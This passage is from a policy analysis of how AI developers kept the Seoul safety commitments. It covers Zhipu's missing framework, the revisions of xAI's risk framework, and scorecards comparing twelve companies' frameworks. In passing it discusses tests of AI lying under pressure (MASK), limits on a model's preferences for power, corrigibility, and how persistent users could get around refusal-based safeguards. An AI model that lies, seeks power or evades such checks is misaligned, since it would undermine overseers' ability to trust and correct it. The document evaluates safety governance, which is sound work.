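These answers describe a company that does some safety work, but they are Zhipu's own account, and the survey did not require it to publish the plan or the test results. If the answers are accurate, the change in testing is a concern. In 2025, Zhipu reported testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks by training a model to excel at dangerous tasks, but it did not name any of those areas a year later. Such tests show what a determined user could get out of a model. They are particularly useful for a developer that releases its weights, because users can do the same training themselves.

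Both surveys also asked whether the company had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and controllable. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Zhipu replied in 2025 that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI". In 2026 its reason was that the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain.

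The first reply was to a question about something else, so it should not be read as Zhipu's excuse for having no safety framework. It would also be a poor excuse, because the Seoul commitments apply whether or not anyone has built AGI, and a model well short of AGI could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Zhipu might have had a better argument that its models were not "frontier" models under the pledge's definition. This would have been hard to maintain by 2026, since by Zhipu's own figures GLM-5.3 matched the leading American models at hacking, though not at coding. The definition does not specify whether a model must match the leaders at everything or only at something, but if the purpose is to prevent severe misuse, matching them at hacking should be enough. It is less clear how Zhipu's models compared in May 2024.

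Some evidence suggests that Zhipu's leadership takes extreme risks seriously. In October 2025, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to the Future of Life Institute, no other chief executive among the nine companies it graded had signed it. But this was another signature that required no immediate sacrifice. A ban would also hold back the leading American companies before it affected Zhipu, so a competitor behind them could favour it for commercial reasons too.

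Zhipu does not seem to have lost much by missing the deadline. By March 2026 it had listed in Hong Kong, and in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) the Beijing government celebrated it as the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose foundation models. The Future of Life Institute ranked it fifth of nine, above xAI, but attributed this largely to China's regulations and criticised Zhipu for deferring to them. Zhipu signed the pledge alongside American companies but still faced American allegations of military ties, which the institute notes and the company denies.

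### The draft that xAI took to Paris

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, after years of warning publicly about the dangers of AI, and Dan Hendrycks advised it on safety. So xAI had people who had thought about severe risks before it signed the commitments. Signing put the young company on the same list as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Refusing would have been awkward, given Musk's warnings.

The first copy of xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* has a file name dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. In that copy, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months". A second copy is dated 20 February.

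Parts of xAI's draft were quite specific. It focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI also proposed to limit Grok's scores on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, but it had not chosen the limits and wrote each threshold as "X%", followed by an example.

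| Test | What it covers | Example threshold | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists in their own fields; 35.4% for the best models in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
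| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

All six example thresholds are below the comparison scores, and existing models had already exceeded four of them. GPT-4, which was almost two years old by then, would have failed both WMDP tests. If xAI had applied these thresholds to a model's underlying ability, it could hardly have released anything competitive.

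The figures make more sense as limits on a model with its safeguards switched on. A model that knows a great deal of virology but refuses to answer dangerous questions would score badly on the virology test, which is what xAI would want. On this reading the examples were strict, because they would have required Grok to be less useful in a virology laboratory than a typical specialist. xAI did not say which reading it intended, but it wrote that safeguards would be adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". It also allowed exceptions where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks, such as a model that helped defenders against cyberattacks more than it helped attackers.

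For the risk of losing control of a model, the draft used measures of honesty and preferences. The MASK test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and xAI's example limit was a lying rate below 50 per cent. Other measures estimated how far a model's preferences favoured outcomes that gave it power. The example limit for coercive power was a correlation below zero, meaning the model would on balance prefer outcomes in which it had less coercive power. xAI also suggested a minimum score for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change its values.

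The list was ambitious, but the draft committed xAI to very little. The Seoul text calls for thresholds that can be checked, and nobody can check a model against a threshold of "X per cent". METR still included the document, labelled as a draft, in its count of twelve published frameworks. A signatory could apparently get credit at the deadline for publishing a framework before settling its most important numbers.

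The draft also applied only to "future models not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to a later version of its framework, xAI (2025) reported that it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024, so both were already in development when the draft came out in February 2025. The first model on xAI's list to begin training after that was Grok 4.1, in about May. xAI had replaced the draft by August, so the draft may never have applied to any model xAI released.

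### Grok 4 and the August version

The promised update was due by 10 May 2025, or by 20 May counting from the second copy. xAI missed both dates. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that leading developers normally publish with a new model. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. Other developers had drawn criticism for publishing such reports late, but xAI seemed to have skipped the report altogether.

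The missing report did not clearly violate xAI's draft, which probably didn't cover Grok 4 and stated only that the company "may publish" test results. Its absence is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise of transparency, whose exemptions could justify a short report but hardly having no report at all.

On 20 August, six months after the draft and more than three months after the first due date, xAI (2025) published a finished *Risk Management Framework*. It covered current models as well as future ones. The six capability thresholds had disappeared, even as placeholders. xAI still planned to run most of the tests, but no score on them would be too high. The limits on a model's preferences for power were gone too. Two numerical limits remained:

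- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- The model must lie less than half the time on MASK.

xAI called these its criteria for deploying a system, and they were real numbers that its own tests could show it had exceeded. In that respect the August version came closer to the Seoul text than the draft had. An outsider could not check the first limit, however, because the questions were internal.

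The first limit also differs from the old thresholds because it restricts how often a model answers, regardless of how much it knows. This is defensible when people can use the model only through the company's own service, because what matters is what reaches the user. But it works only while the model keeps refusing. Two models could both answer 4 per cent of the restricted questions, and the more capable one would do far more damage once somebody found a way around its safeguards. A capability threshold would distinguish between them.

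The chance of getting an answer also rises with repeated attempts. If each question independently had a 5 per cent chance of being answered, someone who asked twenty would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the chances would not be independent, and one answer would not be nearly enough to build a weapon. Still, the limit by itself is a poor measure of how much help a persistent user could get.

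The limit on lying is weak, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass. xAI kept this limit from the February draft, where it was only an example, but dropped the draft's example limits for weapons and hacking.

Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the wording had become weaker in other ways. In the February draft, xAI wrote that it "will" test Grok's safeguards using both internal and qualified external red teams. In the August version, it dropped this promise and wrote only that it may give outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications. Stelling and colleagues also found that "would" had become "may" in several places. For example, under the draft xAI would notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat, whereas under the August version it "may notify" them if it determined that this was warranted.

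The change from "would" to "may" weakened xAI's commitment, but a little less than it seems to. The draft had already qualified its list of emergency steps with "including potentially", and it was about models that did not exist yet. Losing the promise of outside red-teaming matters more, because that promise was one of the few in the draft with a plain "will". xAI was no longer committed to arranging such tests, although outsiders continued to test its models in some form. The August version cites independent assessments that found the models less capable than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks.

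Other changes made the framework stronger. xAI worked with SecureBio, the RAND research institute and others to identify five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. It described filters that detect these topics in users' conversations and block the answers. The February draft had mentioned filters only as something xAI might use. Between the two versions, xAI seems to have built some safeguards while promising less about when it would stop.

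xAI did this with a very small team. In the 2025 survey, it reported three technical staff working on safety research and related improvements to its models, and one on product safety. It also said it had no plan yet for keeping AGI safe but was working on one. Four people could have chosen six numbers in three months, but they would have struggled to run and defend a demanding set of tests for every new model.

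### New laws and a new corporate form

xAI published its next version on 30 December 2025, two days before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. It opened the renamed *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* by declaring that it complied with the law. The company had never mentioned the Seoul commitments in its February draft. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, in place of its own figure of more than a hundred deaths. The two numerical limits from August stayed the same. xAI repeated that it planned to add thresholds for other tests, as it had written four months earlier, but it still had not added any.

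The December version also provides for a review of catastrophic risks before xAI uses a model widely inside the company. The Seoul text had left internal use unclear. But xAI can still release a model that did badly on a particular test if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) borrowed much of the structure and vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, having signed the code's chapter on safety and security. It added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and promised to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year. It also promised to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". This is closer than any earlier version came to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high.

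But in the June version, xAI gives no numerical values for the thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins it refers to. It also no longer names the tests it uses, and it has removed the section on outside review. The promise to stop is now clearer, but an outsider cannot tell when it would apply.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Six placeholders with examples | None | None | No values given |
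| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No value given |
| Lying on MASK | Placeholder, for example under 50% | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No value given |
| Outside red-teaming of safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Planned protection against theft of models | Motivated non-state actors | Motivated non-state actors | Motivated non-state actors | Also insiders and state-sponsored actors |

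xAI dropped the numbers just as it became more worried about its models' abilities. In December it had reported that its models remained below a human professional at cyberattacks, and that it therefore relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. A framework built on thresholds should become more informative at that point, because the company's models are more likely to be near one.

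California's law may have contributed to the vagueness. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A number is easier to violate than a promise to keep risk acceptable, so the law gives companies a reason to remove numbers. But the December version was written for the same law and kept them. The law also requires companies to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and it is unclear whether a description without numbers meets that requirement.

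By the summer of 2026, xAI had joined Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was operating as SpaceXAI, although the June framework is in the name of xAI LLC. The problem with its safety reports continued. The company states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. But when it launched Grok 4.5 in July, a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued that the company may have broken California law by not publishing the required transparency report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #77*, reported the accusation, which is not a legal finding. The newsletter's report is notable because Hendrycks co-founded the center.

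The omission resembles the one with Grok 4 a year earlier, which outsiders could criticise by the standard set in the Seoul commitments. This time, California law also prohibited the omission, and the developer could be fined.

So far, the visible harm to xAI has been to its reputation. The Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in 2026 and moved it from fourth place to seventh. xAI did not answer that year's survey, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The institute graded the August 2025 framework, not the two later versions. The December version would probably have made little difference to the assessment, since it kept the same limits, and the June version came out after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

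None of this seems to have held back xAI's products. Grok 4.5 was the second-best model on one coding test, and the Center for AI Safety judged it to be only months behind the frontier. Some customers or potential employees may have stayed away because of the company's safety record, but they would be hard to count.

### Three explanations for signing

If joining the pledge required little, a company with no framework should have produced an undemanding one on time. xAI did almost exactly that with a draft that appeared on the day the summit opened, exempted every model in development and left the thresholds blank. The draft's suggested figures complicate this explanation, because a company that wanted to do only the minimum didn't need to publish examples that existing models would fail. But xAI adopted only the lenient one, on lying.

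Zhipu is a worse fit. METR counted a draft with blank thresholds, so Zhipu could have met the deadline with a few pages, which would have taken almost no effort for a company already training large models. It published nothing, which suggests that the effort of writing a framework was not the obstacle. The public record is consistent with two other explanations. Zhipu may have seen no benefit in publishing once it had received the credit for signing, or it may have expected publication to cause trouble at home, where thresholds could have looked too restrictive.

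Reputation explains Zhipu's conduct better. The company got attention for signing in May 2024, when the UK government was keen to announce a Chinese signatory, and then did little that outsiders could see. Its mistaken survey answer in 2025 also fits, if Zhipu wanted to appear to have kept its word. But a company concerned about its image could easily have avoided looking bad in later surveys by publishing something. Zhipu's frank answer in 2026 also suggests that it was not trying very hard to hide the failure.

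The timing of xAI's draft suggests that an audience mattered. The company published it when ministers and journalists had gathered in Paris, then missed its own deadline in May, when there was no summit. It released the August version five weeks after Fortune reported that Grok 4's safety report was missing. Either that criticism or the EU's obligations for general-purpose models, which took effect the same month, could explain the date. Concern for its reputation has not been enough to make xAI publish every safety report on time, since the same complaint arose with Grok 4.5.

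Both companies could also have signed sincerely and then found the promises too hard to keep as competition grew. Some evidence supports their sincerity. Musk had warned about AI long before the pledge, Zhipu's chief executive signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, and xAI's first draft contained ideas that would have been demanding if adopted. Competition could explain why xAI did not adopt them. Rivals' models had already passed several of the suggested thresholds, and xAI would have had to develop much better safeguards or fall further behind.

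Competition is a less convincing explanation for the other failures. Publishing a safety report takes little time compared with training a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI published them while competing in the same market. Zhipu could have published a framework without delaying any releases. xAI has not explained why it removed its capability thresholds or its promise of outside red-teaming, so attributing those changes to competition is speculation.

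In 2025, xAI published a framework more than three months after its self-imposed deadline, then published one that complied with California's law two days before the law took effect. The company could evidently meet a deadline when it risked being fined for missing it. This suggests that the pledge alone gave xAI only a weak reason to do the work. It does not show that Musk or his staff were insincere in May 2024, because people can mean a promise and still give it a low priority. The Seoul commitments brought xAI's first framework forward by at most about ten months, since California would have required one by January 2026 anyway.

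No similar comparison is possible for Zhipu, which did not face the Californian deadline in the same way and has taken no public position on the EU's code. The company might have published a framework if Chinese law had required one, or if Beijing had endorsed the Seoul text. Its case shows that a company can sign the Seoul commitments, miss their deadline by more than a year and remain on the list. It is unclear whether a stricter pledge would have stopped Zhipu from signing, because the company never had to decide whether to accept an obligation that anyone would enforce.

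## How demanding the published frameworks are

Twelve signatories published a framework, and most of these frameworks promise little that an outsider could check. The most detailed evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, who released their assessment in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They compared the twelve frameworks with established standards for managing risk in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34 per cent of the available marks, and the median was 18 per cent.

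### How the scoring works

The assessment grew out of ratings by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In October 2024 SaferAI rated companies on everything they had published about safety. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported a new round in July 2025 that used 65 criteria and covered only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework commits a company to future behaviour, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. The narrower scope also stops large companies from gaining marks just by publishing more.

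The 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company chooses which dangers to track, looks for new ones and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it accepts, and which signs of danger call for which level of protection.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and its checks that they keep working.
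- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

On each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 25 means it covers part of it with few details, and 50 means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A framework scores lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked that all the companies had been treated alike. They published more than 100,000 words explaining their scores for about 100 pages of frameworks, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which sentence led to it.

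| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
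| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These are scores for the 2025 texts. Anthropic's, for example, is for the version of May 2025, and several companies have since rewritten theirs.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, so 34 per cent is not a failing grade. The aviation and nuclear power industries took decades to develop the practices on the list. A low score also doesn't show that a company breached the Seoul commitments, which require much less than the 65 criteria do.

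### What a low score means in words

One of the criteria is risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a complete risk tolerance, less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, and no framework contains anything like it.

A company earns up to 80 per cent of the marks for stating its risk tolerance. These marks are split equally among describing it in words, giving probabilities for the scenarios described, and giving numbers for both severity and probability. The other 20 per cent is for consulting the public or regulators, and for justifying any departure from the norms of other industries.

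Anthropic wrote that its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels" but did not say what level is acceptable. Readers can infer something from its capability thresholds, since Anthropic evidently would not accept a model without safeguards that helps people with a science degree make weapons of mass destruction. The reviewers gave it 25 per cent for the description in words and zero for the rest of the criterion, for an overall score of 7 per cent.

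OpenAI did better, with 16 per cent, because it defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back, so a reader can't tell whether it would release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster on that scale, or one in ten. Meta got the highest score, 22 per cent, for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind, which tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", got 4 per cent.

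This criterion is harsh. Under its weights, a company that described its tolerance perfectly in words but gave no probabilities would get only 27 per cent. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on directly, so a company might reasonably decline to publish a number it could not defend. But this does not excuse the vague wording, because describing tolerance in words requires no new science, and Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Naver and Cohere scored only 10 per cent for it.

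### Thresholds, stopping and outside scrutiny

A few of the criteria closely match the Seoul text, including paragraph II's call for thresholds that can be checked. No framework scored above 50 per cent for thresholds described in words or above 25 per cent for numerical thresholds.

The clearest numerical thresholds are for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of average progress in one year. For weapons, most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. Amazon scored 25 per cent because it refers to controlled trials, which compare a group that has access to the model with one that does not. It does not say how large the difference between the groups would have to be.

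Companies seldom run such trials on their most important models. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that none of the nine developers it graded had run one on the flagship model it examined. Without a trial, a company has to infer the result from weaker evidence.

Stelling and colleagues also report that no framework sets a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. This seems unfair to xAI, which scored zero here although its August 2025 framework contained the 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions. However, full marks would have raised xAI's total by less than one percentage point.

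Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks remain too high. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got the top score for their versions of it, which was 50 per cent, and each has a weakness:

| Company | What it promised | What weakens the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Softer wording for models already in use |
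| OpenAI | To halt development at its "Critical" thresholds | Nothing about withdrawing a released model |
| Meta | To stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Leaves the decision to xAI, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

Meta's promise applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which could leave the promise with no effect. If a rival had already released a model that could help with the same attack, the promise would not cover Meta's model, however dangerous that model was.

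METR recorded only whether each framework contains certain elements. It found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. Amazon promised not to deploy a dangerous model but said nothing about ceasing to develop one. So of the twenty companies that pledged in May 2024 or later "not to develop or deploy" such a model, only eight wrote the promise not to develop one into a policy of their own.

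METR disagrees with Stelling and colleagues about xAI here, probably because METR looked for a condition that would stop development, while the criterion Stelling and colleagues scored also gives credit for shutting down a system already in use.

The promise to stop also has little effect on the totals. Stelling and colleagues weight it at about 3 per cent of the overall score, so a company that deleted it would lose at most three points. Anthropic would have lost less than two. If this promise is the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the totals are a poor measure of how well a framework carries out that text.

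On outside scrutiny, G42 scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a similar review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they had worked. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on letting outsiders repeat their tests of dangerous capabilities. All twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII of the Seoul text allow companies to leave out such commitments.

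Companies' practices are not much more reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost none of the nine developers had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid outside testers, which the reviewers thought limited the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that some external testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely.

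### Early adopters and newcomers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Stelling and colleagues do not compare the two groups, so the averages below are new calculations from their scores, weighting every company equally.

| | Three early adopters | Nine newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 29% | 16% |
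| Risk identification | 27% | 13% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 23% | 15% |
| Risk treatment | 35% | 16% |
| Risk governance | 32% | 19% |
| Thresholds in words | 42% | 23% |
| Thresholds in numbers | 20% | 9% |
| Promise to stop | 37% | 26% |
| Outside audit | 45% | 24% |

If the eight signatories without a framework count as zero, the average score is about 11 per cent for all twenty signatories, 13 per cent for the original sixteen, and 7 per cent for the four that joined in February 2025. IBM and Samsung published related documents that might earn a few marks, but if both matched Cohere's 8 per cent, the overall average would rise only to 12 per cent.

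Weighting every company equally makes the pledge look weaker than it is, because the early adopters are also the leading developers. If each early adopter counted as much as twenty other companies, as in the earlier example based on Harstad's model, the average for all signatories would be 24 per cent. The many companies with weak or missing frameworks matter less on this view, unless they catch up.

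The companies that started without a framework have the weaker ones, which fits the prediction that companies joined because the pledge required little of them. But the groups overlap. G42 and Meta both scored higher than Google DeepMind, whose governance score of 12 per cent was below those of seven newcomers.

G42's place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The advice may well have improved the framework, but it may also have made it resemble the checklist. Without G42, the newcomers' average falls to 15 per cent, so the comparison does not depend on G42.

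The newcomers copied the structure of the early adopters' frameworks more fully than the content. METR checked the frameworks for nine elements, from capability thresholds to a procedure for updating the policy. All three early adopters have all nine, and the newcomers have 6.9 on average, or 77 per cent as many. On Stelling and colleagues' scores, the newcomers reach only 54 per cent of the early adopters' level. Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks both have all nine elements, for example, but Microsoft's scores 18 per cent and Anthropic's 34 per cent.

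A lack of time or staff could explain this for a start-up like Magic, but hardly for Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. Scientific uncertainty is a better excuse for weak risk analysis than for weak governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, whereas banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A framework that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 39 per cent for risk analysis and 75 per cent for governance, while the medians are 17 and 20 per cent. Most of the frameworks give no role to an executive risk officer or a management risk committee, and seven of the twelve, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit.

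Cohere, which ranked last, explained some of its omissions. It said it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because studies of these dangers used immature methods and often did not explain clearly how the harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues criticize Cohere for not saying what evidence would change its position. A company that sells models to businesses and is some way behind the frontier may be right to worry more about insecure code, but that makes it odd that Cohere signed a pledge about severe risks from frontier AI.

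All of this concerns depth on paper. Depth in the sense that Downs and colleagues used could be greater among the newcomers, since the early adopters may have changed nothing. Eight of the newcomers had no framework when they signed and have since published ones that score 16 per cent on average. The other, Magic, had already published its framework.

Even among the newcomers, a high score can reflect existing practice. Amazon scored highest of all twelve for its measures against model theft, after giving nearly three pages of details such as encryption standards and hardware security keys. Its framework presents these as current practices, many of them from its cloud-computing business. They may be excellent protection, but Amazon would have had them without the Seoul commitments.

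### What a smaller club might have promised

According to the theory of the trade-off, a demanding agreement is easier to reach among a few willing parties. The obvious candidates in 2024 were the three early adopters. No reluctant company had any say over their first frameworks, but their 2025 texts still averaged only 29 per cent. A pledge limited to what these three were already prepared to promise would have covered few companies and, by this standard, still been fairly shallow.

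The three companies could have scored higher by learning from one another. Taking the highest score among them on each criterion gives a total of roughly 45 per cent. For example, Google DeepMind could have borrowed OpenAI's board committee on safety, and OpenAI could have borrowed Anthropic's fixed schedule for repeating tests. The same calculation for all twelve companies gives 54 per cent, the figure that Stelling and colleagues report. The newcomers' better promises therefore add about nine percentage points. They include G42's risk committee, Nvidia's regular safety drills and Meta's process for adding new kinds of risk. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as frontier developers has the best score.

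The formal models leave out this benefit of breadth because parties in them contribute only effort, not ideas. The benefit may be smaller than it looks. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with less capable AI models can promise more freely because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

There are two reasons to doubt that the 29 per cent figure shows what a three-company agreement would have achieved. First, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decided separately what to put in their frameworks. Like the coalition members in Harstad's model, they might have accepted more if each had known that the other two were also bound. Second, the scored texts date from 2025, and a revision that year had made Google DeepMind's somewhat less precise. Its earlier version might have scored higher.

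The scores show that nobody had a set of strict rules to offer, so the Seoul drafters can't have given one up to attract more companies.

### Where other assessments agree and clash

The Midas Project (2025) published the first report card, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, within days of the deadline. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and urged the signatories to follow through.

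Meta was among the failures in that tracker but came fourth of twelve in the later scoring. These results are compatible, because the Midas Project asked whether a company had done everything it promised, while Stelling and colleagues measured how much of a long list its framework covered. For example, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75 per cent for stating what level of security such a model would need. On a sceptical reading, "commercially practicable" lets Meta do less whenever more would be expensive. They acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so even a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model could earn marks.

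The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Seven experts in AI and AI governance graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. For the area on safety frameworks, SaferAI supplied its indicators and evidence, but the panel did its own grading. The index is therefore a second opinion on partly the same material. The area on risk assessment is more independent, because its grades are based on the tests companies carried out rather than on what they promised.

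| Company | Framework score, 2025 texts | Index grade for framework, 2026 | Index grade for risk assessment, 2026 | Index total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | D− | 0.65 |
| Zhipu | No framework | D− | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No framework | D− | F | 0.87 |
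| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | 0.33 |

The two assessments rank the companies with frameworks in nearly the same order but differ a great deal in how highly they rate them. A framework that earned a third of the marks in one got a B minus in the other, after some revision. Whether the leaders' frameworks are "demanding" therefore depends heavily on the standard used, but the finding that Anthropic and OpenAI promise more than xAI does not.

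Zhipu and Alibaba have no frameworks, but reviewers still gave them a D minus in that area. They got some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. This is one of the few visible rewards for signing, and it is very small. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments and still got an F. Zhipu finished above xAI overall mainly because xAI failed the area on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexualised images of children.

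Google DeepMind and Meta are the only two companies whose frameworks swap places between rankings. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, put them much further apart, with Google DeepMind at 20 per cent and Meta at 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that these other assessments count research and published test results, where Google DeepMind is strong, while its framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The grades for risk assessment support this, since Google DeepMind earned a C plus for its testing, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can do more than its framework requires, or less than outsiders expect, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

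That does not explain why the index also preferred Google DeepMind's framework itself. The index's reviewers read a newer version of the framework and praised how it matched levels of security to levels of danger. But Meta's lead in the earlier scoring was less than one point before rounding, and it would have disappeared if the reviewers had marked one item, Meta's promise to stop, one step lower, at 25 per cent instead of 50.

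## Whether the commitments grew deeper or shallower over time

Supporters of broad pledges often argue that an agreement can require little at first and become more demanding once everybody has joined. Responsible Care did this, though it took more than a decade. Since the Seoul summit, the leading companies have promised to publish more about the risks of their models, but most have softened their promises to stop. State laws now require the largest developers, a much smaller group than the twenty signatories, to publish a framework.

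### What the revisions changed

xAI was not the only company to become less specific as its models improved. Four other leading developers have made large revisions, and each strengthened some parts of its framework while weakening others.

| Company | Versions compared | Stronger | Weaker or less definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) and 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular risk reports; outside reviewers free to criticise them | No unconditional promise to hold back a dangerous model |
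| OpenAI | First version (December 2023) and version 2 (April 2025) | Reports on safeguards; tighter biological and chemical thresholds | Mass manipulation dropped; safeguards adjustable after a rival's release |
| Meta | 1.1 (2025) and 2 (April 2026) | Loss of control added; a safety report with each major release | "Develop with Mitigations" in place of a promise to stop |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (February 2025) and 3 (September 2025) | Harmful manipulation added | Less precise thresholds; governance bodies no longer named; a provision on risk relative to competitors |

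Anthropic made the most significant change. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the second list "unilaterally".

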